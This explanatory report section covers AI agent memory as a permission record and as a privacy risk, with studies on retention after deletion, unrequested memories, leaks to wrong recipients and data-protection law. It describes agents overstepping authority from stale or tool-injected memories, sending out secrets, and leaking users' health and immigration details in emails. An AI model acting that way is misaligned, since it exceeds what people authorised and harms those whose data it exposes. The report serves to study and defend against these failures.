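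### Keeping permissions in memory or outside it

These results are a strong argument against using an agent's memory as the official record of what it may do. Some methods improve the memory, but each has drawbacks. In the study by Cerruti and colleagues, rebuilding the memory from the full history after every three batches reduced unauthorised actions from 27.7% to 4.3%, and slightly more legitimate requests went through. However, the model that wrote the memory needed up to three times as much input, and the errors could return with the next updates. Keeping only permissions whose cited sources all had the right to grant them reduced unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but the share of legitimate requests that went through fell from 93.1% to 53.2%.

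Another possible improvement is to label each memory with whose authority it has. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 49 combinations of memory design and model. In 48 of them, some statements from a tool or document were stored in memory as if the user had approved them. Adding labels cut unauthorised actions in a full test from 16.9% to 0%, with almost no change in ordinary work. But such a label would not show whether a permission is still in force, which is the question in session 15. The release manager did write that one approval was enough, so the label would still be accurate after the permission expired on Monday.

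The alternative is a separate system that holds the permissions and checks each action before it happens. Choi and colleagues compared two runs in which a model proposed eight unauthorised actions each. In the first, the software carried out whatever the model proposed, and all eight went through. In the second, the software first checked each proposal against an exact record of granted permissions, and none went through.

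*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes Portico, a system that gives a coding agent access to a resource for one part of a task and withdraws it when that part is finished. In a small test, Portico rejected all ten attempts to use the access after withdrawing it. A comparison system that granted the same access but never withdrew it allowed all ten. The protection depends on every tool call passing through Portico.

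An external check can enforce only the rules it contains. In one experiment by Shen and colleagues, agents with tools had a revoked policy in memory that could lead them to take dangerous actions, such as sending out a secret. A safeguard at the tools blocked certain shell commands but had no information about the policy. Agents used a dangerous tool in 17.2% of runs, with or without the safeguard. When the revoked policy was filtered out of their memory, the rate was 2.2%. A deploy tool that blocks suspicious commands would likewise have accepted the release agent's command in session 15, because an ordinary deploy command doesn't look suspicious.

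A check on actions also can't replace the limits on what an agent reads. *DelegateGuard* (2026) includes a proof that a permission check which ignores the content and amount of data can't stop a leak through a permitted channel that outsiders can see. The release agent is allowed to email customers, so a check of that permission would pass an email mentioning that the largest account in West is leaving. To prevent this, the company has to keep the contract out of the agent's context when the agent writes to customers, or inspect the emails.

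For most companies, the biggest drawback will probably be the extra work for people. The release manager granted the exception in a chat message because that was quick. With an external system, the manager would have to enter it in the deploy tool, with a scope and an end date. This takes longer, but the form would have required the detail that the agent's memory lost.

The agent's memory can still hold useful knowledge about permissions, such as who usually approves billing changes or where to look up the current rule. But the external system should decide each time whether an action is allowed. That system also needs the complete set of grants, including those that look redundant. Like the agent, a deploy tool that stored only a list of who may deploy today could not distinguish World A from World B.

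## Privacy and deletion

A fuller note at the end of session 14 might have prevented the mistake in session 15. Suppose the release agent had written:

> One approval is enough until Monday. Sam, the second reviewer, is off after surgery.

The end date would probably have kept the agent from treating the exception as a rule, and the reason would have helped a new engineer recognize it as an exception. But the note also reveals Sam's surgery to everyone who can open deploys.md. Sam told only the release manager about the surgery and had no say in what the agent wrote down.

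Details such as names, dates, reasons and exact words make a record useful for an audit, but they are often personal information. They can be about the user, a colleague, or a customer who has never used the agent. The agent also reads the record and can repeat its contents in an email to someone else.

### Four kinds of removal

If Sam asks the company to delete the sentence about surgery, the request could mean four different things:

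| Removal from | Effect | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| View | People no longer see the sentence in the memory list | The agent can still receive it |
| Retrieval | The agent no longer receives it | The stored record |
| Storage | The working copy is gone | Backups, logs and notes that the agent derived from it |
| Backups and logs | The last copies of the record are gone | Anything a model learned from the text in training |

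OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes separate controls for suppressing a fact and deleting it. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a fact but leaves its source in place. Deleting a saved memory doesn't delete the chat in which the user mentioned the fact, and the memory can remain after the chat is deleted. To remove the fact, the user has to delete both, along with any copies in files, archived chats and connected apps. OpenAI may still keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. It may also use chats and memories from personal accounts for training unless the user has turned that setting off.

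Ding and colleagues point out that deletion can itself reveal something. If the phrase after "Sam is off" were blacked out, most coworkers would suspect that the reason was medical or otherwise private.

### What the visible memory leaves out

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested how much five consumer assistants retain beyond what they show their users. The assistants were ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika. The researchers invented two people with 83 attributes each, ranging from diet and job title to self-harm. In June and July 2026, they used software to play these people in about 3,800 sessions on free accounts.

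In the ordinary accounts, the invented users mentioned their attributes while asking for help with something else, and never asked the assistant to remember them. The researchers then deleted the chats but kept the saved memory. They looked for each attribute in the memory list that a user can open, and also asked the assistant about each one by name.

| Assistant | Attributes in the visible memory | Attributes revealed by specific questions | Gap in points |
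|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 31.3 |
| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% | 30.1 |
| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% | 34.9 |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 0.0 |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% | 9.6 |
| Average | 20.7% | 41.9% | 21.2 |

On average, the visible memory contained about half as many attributes as the answers. Gemini and Copilot displayed none of the attributes, so every attribute in their answers counts as hidden. For the other three assistants, the gap between the answers and the visible memory averaged 13.6 points.

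Claude's gap of 0.0 means that the two totals were equal, not that the same attributes appeared in both places. Its visible memory contained 21 attributes, and its answers revealed five others.

Asking an assistant what it remembers is also an unreliable way to inspect its memory. The table counts an attribute if the assistant revealed it even once when asked repeatedly. Only 35.0% of ChatGPT's individual answers contained the right value, so a user who asked about each attribute only once would have missed many of them.

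OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's memory summary can omit details. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that builds ChatGPT's memory from many conversations, and a page where users can review the highlights. OpenAI began introducing this version in June 2026, first for paying users in the US and later for free accounts, so the accounts that Jarin and colleagues tested may have used either the old list or the new summary.

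In another set of accounts, the invented users pasted in text, such as an old email, that contained phrases like "remember this". Copilot stored 65.1% of attributes, up from 39.8%, and Claude stored 47.0%, up from 31.3%. Claude stored no identifiers, such as phone numbers, in the ordinary accounts, but stored half of them when they came in pasted text. A user could cause this by accident when asking for help with a forwarded message.

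### After the user deletes everything

Jarin and colleagues also deleted the saved memories, waited 48 hours and asked the same questions again. The table shows the share of answers that contained the right value. (The first figure for Replika is calculated from the published average.)

| Assistant | Ordinary accounts, only chats deleted | Ordinary accounts, everything deleted | Accounts with pasted text, everything deleted |
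|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 1.9% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | 17.8% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 7.9% |

Some of these answers could be lucky guesses. The best test would be to ask a new account that had never received the facts the same questions, but Jarin and colleagues report no such control. Instead, they gave the invented people unusual attributes and used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to check that the values were improbable.

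This method works well for rare facts. After deletion, ChatGPT still mentioned the user's ulcerative colitis, US work visa approval and estrangement from their parents, which it is unlikely to have guessed. The method is weaker for attributes with few possible values, such as gender or relationship status. GPT-2's guesses also don't show what a much stronger model would guess when asked directly.

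The results for Claude and Gemini partly make up for the missing control. In the ordinary accounts, they answered the same questions and got almost none right, so the questions didn't give the answers away. Other assistants may guess more readily, though. Jarin and colleagues labelled false answers separately, and the rate of false answers after deletion would have helped show how much the assistants guessed.

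Copilot's results are particularly hard to interpret. In the ordinary accounts, deleting its saved memory barely changed its answers, so either the deletion failed or the answers had never come from that memory. But in the accounts with pasted text, deletion left only 1.9%.

Gemini's results also vary for no clear reason. Its option to delete all memories was unavailable, so the researchers repeated the steps they had used to delete the chats. The procedure appears to have been the same both times, but it left 10.3% of answers correct on one occasion and none on the other.

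Slow deletion could explain some of this. OpenAI warns that deletions take time to spread through its systems, and says it may take up to 30 days to delete what ChatGPT learned from past chats after a user turns that feature off. Repeating the test a month later would help distinguish slow deletion from failed deletion.

Each percentage in the table is based on about 500 answers, but these came from only two accounts, whose invented users were deliberately given unusual attributes. The study is good evidence that some facts remain for at least two days after a user tries to delete them. It can't establish how often this happens to ordinary users or reliably rank the assistants.

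### Memories that nobody asked for

Jarin and colleagues cite a finding from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) that users had not initiated 96% of ChatGPT's memory entries. Dash, Wu and colleagues studied 2,050 entries from people who had requested their ChatGPT data and donated it to research. The researchers searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", and found an explicit request in 84 cases, or 4%.

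A search like this misses requests worded differently, such as "from now on, call me Alex". The figure also doesn't show that users objected to the other memories, or that OpenAI hid the practice. Its documentation stated that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked. The documentation also indicated that ChatGPT would not proactively save sensitive information, yet 35% of participants had health information in their memories. That percentage relies on labels assigned by a model, which agreed with human reviewers on 74% of the personal-data labels they checked.

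In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) found almost the same share, 95.4%, in 7,051 entries from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They also searched for Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu phrases and allowed for misspellings. Their finding that 41% of entries contained health information is less convincing, because most of those entries recorded things like age or occupation, and the model that labelled them also rated 82% of all entries as posing no privacy risk. Both studies cover ChatGPT's older list of saved memories.

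### The right fact for the wrong person

A memory can be accurate and welcome in one conversation and harmful in another. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) explains the theory of contextual integrity, under which the appropriateness of a flow of information depends on the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Sam's surgery is an appropriate topic with the release manager or a doctor, but not with a customer waiting for the billing program.

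*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar et al., 2025) is a benchmark based on this idea. It uses ten fictional people with an average of 147 attributes each. A model receives all of a person's attributes as memories and writes messages to recipients such as a landlord, an employer or a financial adviser. Another model labelled which attributes were necessary and which were inappropriate for each message, and the benchmark counts only the clear cases. For example, high blood pressure belongs in a message to a doctor but not in a request for investment advice.

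| Model | Attributes revealed inappropriately at least once | Necessary attributes shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

These models are old, and the middle column describes a long period of use, not a typical message. It counts an attribute if the model revealed it in any unsuitable message, with five attempts at each. For GPT-5, the share was 0.1% after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks and 25.1% when the model attempted each task five times. If an agent has a probability p of disclosing a fact in each message, the probability that it does so at least once in n independent messages is

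1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A release agent with a 1% chance of mentioning Sam's surgery in each email would have a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 emails.

Telling the models to protect privacy did not solve the problem, because they tended to share everything or nothing. They could often identify the relevant area of a person's life but not which details the recipient needed.

Jarin and colleagues tested a similar risk with a real product. They let Gemini send emails from accounts that still had their memories, and counted an attribute as leaked if it reached the recipient without having appeared in the current session. The leakage rate was 31.9%, and 59 of the 83 attributes leaked at least once, including a home address, immigration status and emergency surgery after a miscarriage. The researchers used prompts meant to draw out particular attributes, so ordinary emails would probably reveal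 fewer. The other four assistants didn't send emails on their own in these tests.

An agent can also disclose a fact that nobody told it. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. A later session includes a public directory in which that code stands for counselling at a particular clinic. Together, these records show where and when the user is going to counselling.

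The researchers built 288 cases of this kind, in which a later task didn't require the sensitive fact. Across six memory systems with a small Qwen model, the agent stated the complete fact in at least two of three attempts in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. The rate rose to 22.9% when the model received the whole history and was zero when it received none. FORGETMENOT lacks this kind of no-history control. A person approving these memories one at a time would have had no reason to reject any of them.

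### Facts that survive the deletion of a message

Scattered clues also make facts hard to delete. *MemCut* (2026) tested this with 456 facts about users. Deleting the message that stated each fact, and the notes derived from it, lowered the assistant's accuracy on questions about the facts by 12 to 50 percentage points. But 85% to 99% of the facts could still be recovered from the remaining records. Only 1.8% of the other evidence for a fact came from the same session as the deleted message.

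A wider cleanup searched for related records and deleted up to ten of them. It still left 48% to 86% of the facts recoverable, although deleting the right ten records could have removed all the known evidence for any one fact. In the release agent's case, the company could delete the sentence about surgery and still have a calendar entry for Sam's hospital visit, a request to cover Sam's reviews and a get-well message.

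Deleted information can return to an agent's memory. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) gives the example of a private code that a user deletes after the agent has copied it into a summary. The benchmark separately measures whether the agent can still produce the code, whether it writes the code back into memory, and whether the code reappears in a fresh session. An operator needs all three checks, because blocking new writes doesn't remove copies already in memory.

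### Rights to see, correct and erase

Privacy laws give people some control over these records, even when someone else operates the agent. The most relevant are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the European Union and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). The CCPA applies mainly to larger businesses and has fully covered their employees since 2023.

| Right | GDPR | California | Sam's case |
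|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A copy of one's personal data | The personal information a business has collected | Sam can ask what the agent's records contain about Sam |
| Correction | Inaccurate or incomplete data | Inaccurate information | Sam can correct a wrong reason for the absence |
| Erasure | Data the organisation no longer needs, among other grounds | Information the business collected from the person | California's right may not cover what the manager wrote about Sam |

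The rights under both laws apply to a memory file, summary or log that contains information about an identifiable person, even if an agent wrote it. The right of access has already proved useful, since the data that Dash, Wu and colleagues studied came from GDPR requests. But an organisation answering such a request also has to protect other people in the same records, so Sam's copy shouldn't include a colleague's medical appointment recorded on the next line.

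California residents can also use a platform called DROP to send one deletion request to all registered data brokers. These brokers sell information about people they have no direct relationship with, so DROP is not a general way to delete an assistant's memories.

Data protection authorities have begun to explain how existing law applies to agents. Egemenoglu's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI* lists four documents published between November 2025 and March 2026. The most useful for agent memory is *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from the Spanish authority, the AEPD. According to Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR*, the AEPD asks organisations to separate memories by purpose and by user, set strict retention periods, and design memory so that people can exercise their rights. NAVEX's *A closer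 look at Spain's agentic AI and data protection guidance* adds that organisations should be able to catalogue stored memories, search them by content and erase them.

Searching by content is important because an organisation can't correct or erase a record it can't find. According to Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026), the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) raised this problem in January 2026. Data can flow through an agent's tools and records in such complex ways that organisations struggle to identify or change one person's data. The ICO's report sets out early thinking and is not formal guidance.

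Organisations have trouble erasing personal data even from ordinary systems. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a 2025 inspection by 32 European regulators found weak procedures for handling erasure requests, and some organisations that used inadequate anonymisation instead of deletion. Removing Sam's name from the note would be inadequate anonymisation, because colleagues would still know who the second reviewer was.

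### When the company has to keep the record

Under the GDPR, an organisation can refuse to erase data that another law requires it to keep, or that it needs for a legal claim. California law also has exceptions to the right to deletion. Once the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies, it could therefore justify keeping part of a high-risk system's log after an erasure request, but it wouldn't justify leaving the same information in the agent's working memory.

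A legal hold is an instruction to preserve records that may be relevant to a lawsuit or investigation. It can override a company's normal deletion schedule. In May 2025, for example, a US court in a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those from conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended that September.

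Suppose a customer sues over the deploy in session 15 while Sam's erasure request is pending. The company would need the memory file as it was on that Wednesday, the approval count and the manager's message. It could remove Sam's sentence from the agent's memory at once, keep a copy of the evidence that only its lawyers can open, and erase that copy when the legal hold ends. If the reason for Sam's absence doesn't matter to the case, the lawyers may agree to redact it sooner.

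Regulators also want good records. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection* notes that the AEPD sees logging as a way to trace where personal data came from and how an agent used it. apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output* adds that organisations need this traceability to answer requests for access or erasure. Yet the AEPD recommends "no log" or zero-retention settings for components such as language models. These recommendations are compatible if the organisation keeps one well-protected log and its suppliers keep none. It is less clear how much personal information an operator needs in that log, which ICO's *Innovation opportunities* lists as a question for research.

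### What privacy measures cost an audit

Each way of protecting people in these records takes something away from whoever has to check the agent's work:

| Measure | Privacy benefit | Cost to an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal logging | Sensitive details never enter the record | Nobody can recover a detail that later proves important |
| Expiry | Old details disappear on a set date | Older actions become hard to explain |
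| Separate stores | Each person or agent can open only part of the memory | The auditor needs access to several stores |
| Redaction | Sensitive words disappear from an otherwise complete record | The auditor can't check claims that depend on those words |
| Local storage | The provider and colleagues can't browse the memory | The auditor depends on the owner of the device |
| Consent at writing | The user can refuse an entry | Refused entries are missing, perhaps including unflattering ones |

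**Minimal logging** is the strongest protection because a company can't leak what it never recorded. It can start with the user's request. Dash, Wu and colleagues trained models to rephrase sensitive messages, for instance turning "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about ways to quit. More than 94% of the rephrased messages no longer tied the sensitive information to the user. But if the log kept only the rephrased message, an auditor might not understand why the agent gave personal advice.

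**Expiry** would have helped with both problems in session 14. If the whole note had expired on Monday, the agent would not have used the exception on Wednesday, and working memory would no longer have mentioned Sam's surgery. The log has to last longer because people may question a deploy months later. A company can therefore set a memory to expire soon and keep the evidence for it in a restricted log until a later date.

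**Separate stores** limit how many people and agents can read a given fact. ChatGPT's project-only memory, for instance, prevents chats in a project from drawing on chats outside it. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues study a weaker separation in *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory*, where the model still receives all the memories but grouped by subject. Grouping may help a model ignore health memories when the task is about money. It seems less likely to help with the errors that Mireshghallah and colleagues found within a relevant subject, such as telling an employer the diagnosis when the dates of absence would be enough.

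**Redaction** often removes little that an auditor needs, because the sensitive part of a record rarely explains the action. An auditor of session 15, for example, needs to know that the second reviewer was away and until when, but not why. The operator can keep proof that a redaction took place, as Kodathala's gateway does. The MemCut results suggest that redacting one sentence won't hide a fact that other records also reveal.

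**Local storage** gives only partial privacy if the model runs elsewhere. An agent on the manager's laptop still sends the relevant memories to the model's provider with each request. Jarin and colleagues suggest keeping highly sensitive memories on the device and sending only a version that hides the details. The company would then have to arrange access to those memories in advance. Otherwise, an employee who leaves with the laptop could take the only explanation of a deploy.

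**Consent at writing** interferes with an audit the least, and can even help it by recording who approved an entry. Jarin and colleagues recommend a short notice whenever an assistant stores something, giving the type of information, the purpose and how long the assistant will keep it. These notices take up the user's attention, and people may start to approve them without reading them. The notice also goes to the wrong person when the entry is about someone else. The release manager could have approved the note about surgery without Sam knowing about it.

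For the release agent, the company could combine three of these measures. The working memory would contain "One approval is enough until Monday; the second reviewer is away", with no mention of the surgery, and the entry would expire on Monday. The manager's original message would stay in a log that only a few people can open, with its own deletion date.
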